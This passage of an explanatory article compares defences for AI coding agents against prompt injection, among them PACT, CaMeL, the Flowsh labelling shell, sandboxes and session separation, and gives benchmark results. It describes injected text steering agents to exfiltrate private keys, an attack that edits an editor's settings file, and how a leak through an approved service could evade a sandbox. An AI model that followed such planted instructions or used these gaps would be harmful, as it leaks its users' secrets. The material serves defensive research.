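| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4% | 28.9% | 42.3% | 96.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8% | 30.9% | 46.4% | 88.9% |

PACT clearly reduced task completion less than CaMeL did. The evidence on security is weaker, because there were only 27 attacks and the two Qwen models resisted 26 of them with no defence. The better reason to expect PACT to stop new attacks is that its rules don't depend on how an attack is worded.

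### Why coding is harder

The tools in AgentDojo have predictable effects. A tool that sends email takes a recipient and a message, so a system can check both before the tool runs. But a short shell command may start a program that opens hundreds of files and contacts a server, and none of this appears in the command.

PACT's finer checks don't help much here, because PACT treats a shell command as a single argument that outside text must not determine. But coding agents constantly build commands from outside text. For example, an agent reads the name of a failing test in the output and then reruns that test.

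Hiding untrusted text from a coding agent is also difficult, because the agent has to read a function to repair it, whereas an assistant can forward an email without reading it. If every file in a repository is untrusted, the agent's context becomes untrusted when it opens the first file and stays untrusted for the rest of the session.

### Flowsh checks what commands do

Flowsh, a shell that Kim and colleagues built, watches each command as it runs instead of trying to predict its effects. It runs the command in a sandbox, records every file the command opens and sends all network traffic through a proxy. The command's label combines everything that could have influenced it:

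label of command = label of context ⊔ labels of files opened ⊔ labels of servers contacted

Here ⊔ combines labels as Denning's ⊕ does. If the shop's test suite loads `.env`, Flowsh records the read and marks the test output as private, even though the file doesn't appear in the command.

Flowsh holds a command's file changes in a temporary layer until the command has finished, then checks them and either applies or discards them. But it checks each network request before sending it, because nobody can take back data that a server has received. Flowsh also stores labels with the files, so a file labeled private is still treated as private when the agent opens it in another session.

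Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh with GPT-6.2 Sol on two sets of tasks. The first, Terminal-Bench, contains 89 tasks for an agent with a shell and includes no attacks. The second contains 17 tasks from office and software work, such as triaging bug reports or fixing a GitHub issue, and the researchers built 19 attacks on them. As a worst case, they assumed that the attacker controlled everything the model did once it had read the planted text. The table shows the results when nobody was available to approve anything.

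| Defence | Office and software tasks completed | Terminal-Bench tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox, which allows everything | 94.1% | 77.9% | 51 of 51 |
| Standard sandbox, modelled on Claude Code's | 76.5% | 64.8% | 3 of 39 |
| Strict sandbox, with no file changes and little network access | 47.1% | 2.2% | 0 of 39 |
| Labels that treat all command output as untrusted and private | 35.3% | 21.3% | 0 of 32 |
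| Flowsh | 58.8% | 61.8% | 0 of 40 |

Watching commands helped Flowsh complete far more tasks. An agent that instead treated all command output as untrusted and private completed only 21.3% of the Terminal-Bench tasks, about a third of Flowsh's rate. The standard sandbox completed more tasks than Flowsh in both sets. It failed to stop an attack three times, all in repeated runs of one attack that changed a code editor's settings file.

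But the standard sandbox could easily block these attacks. All eight that tried to steal data sent it to the attacker's own server, which a list of approved destinations would exclude. Unlike the Claude Cowork leak, none went through an approved service. Flowsh might miss such a leak too, because it gives each server a single label, regardless of which account receives the data. If the developer had listed Anthropic's API as a permitted reader, an upload to the attacker's account there would pass. Kim and colleagues suggest that a later version could also check which credentials a request uses.

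Terminal-Bench tested Flowsh under easier conditions than the shop did. The researchers labelled the files in the Terminal-Bench tasks as trusted and public, so the agent rarely had to handle untrusted text and secret data together. With approvals available, Flowsh failed 86 of 267 runs. Labels didn't cause all of these failures, since 21 of the failed runs needed a program to keep running in the background, which Flowsh doesn't allow.

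Completed tasks took 17% to 34% longer with Flowsh than with the lax sandbox and used 17% to 55% more tokens. A developer would probably mind the delay less than the lost tasks.

### Releasing private data

Some tasks can't succeed unless private data leaves the computer. Testing the shop's rejected payment key, for example, means sending it to the provider.

Secrecy labels that name permitted readers can let the agent send the payment key to the provider without an exception. The key's label lists the developer and the provider, so the agent may send it to the provider but not to a stranger, even after reading the stranger's text. However, the same file holds a database password that only the developer may read. Flowsh gives each file one label, so that label can list only the developer. Before the agent could send the key to the provider, the developer would have to move it to a separate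 file or approve the request.

In other cases a person has to decide, such as when a company wants to publish a repair to a confidential program or include part of a private log in a bug report. When Flowsh blocks a request, it reports the destination to the agent, which can then ask for approval to try again. The approval covers one command and only the destinations the user has agreed to.

With approvals available, Flowsh completed 88.2% of the office and software tasks, up from 58.8%. It made 1.2 approval requests per completed task there and 0.4 on Terminal-Bench, where the lax sandbox would have needed 9.7 to check every action it could not guarantee to be safe. In 39 of 45 attacks, Flowsh's first request was for the attack itself, so the approver had not already clicked through a series of harmless requests.

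The approver in this trial was a program that never made a mistake, whereas most of the human testers in Anthropic's study failed to reject a dangerous command. Flowsh can show the user which data would go where, but Kim and colleagues have not tested whether this helps people make better decisions.

When everything in the context is trusted, Flowsh's rule also allows private data to be released without approval. The prompt in Anthropic's February exercise would probably have counted as trusted, because an employee typed it. The exception would probably also allow a leak caused by the model's own mistake. Developers can remove the exception, but the agent would then need approval for more of its ordinary work.

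### Separating sessions

A simpler rule, based on Willison's lethal trifecta, needs no labels. It allows each session any two of private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out, but never all three.

| The session has | It lacks | Work it allows in the shop | Work it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private data and repository files | Network access | Fixing the one-cent error with `.env` available | Looking up an unfamiliar error online |
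| Repository files and network access | Private data | Updating an outside package | Testing the real payment key |
| Private data and network access | Text from outsiders | Sending the provider a test request that the developer wrote | Reading the shop's code to see why the key fails |

The third kind of session is of little use to a coding agent. It could not open the repository, and even the provider's reply would count as outside text unless the developer trusted the provider completely.

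The Flowsh trial gives some idea of how much work the rule affects. Of the 17 office and software tasks, nine needed both private data and untrusted text. Without approvals, the agent completed only 6 of 27 runs of those nine tasks, compared with all 24 runs of the other eight. Separating sessions would probably disrupt many of the same tasks, though it would still allow a task that uses both kinds of data but doesn't need to send anything out.

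The rule is much harder to follow when the source code itself is confidential, because every session that opens the project then has private data, and nearly every project contains text from outsiders. The agent would have to work offline, with its packages installed in advance, as Codex does by default in the cloud.

Files can also carry data from one session to another. If an agent working offline copied the payment key into a source file, a later session with network access could publish that file, even though neither session started with all three conditions. Flowsh's stored labels would flag the file, but under the simpler rule someone has to inspect what passes between sessions.

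The shop's developer could avoid most of these problems by keeping the currency settings in a separate file and putting dummy keys in the `.env` that the tests load. The agent could then repair the test with full network access and have no real key to leak. Only investigating the rejected payment key would still require the real key, and the developer could run that request without the agent.
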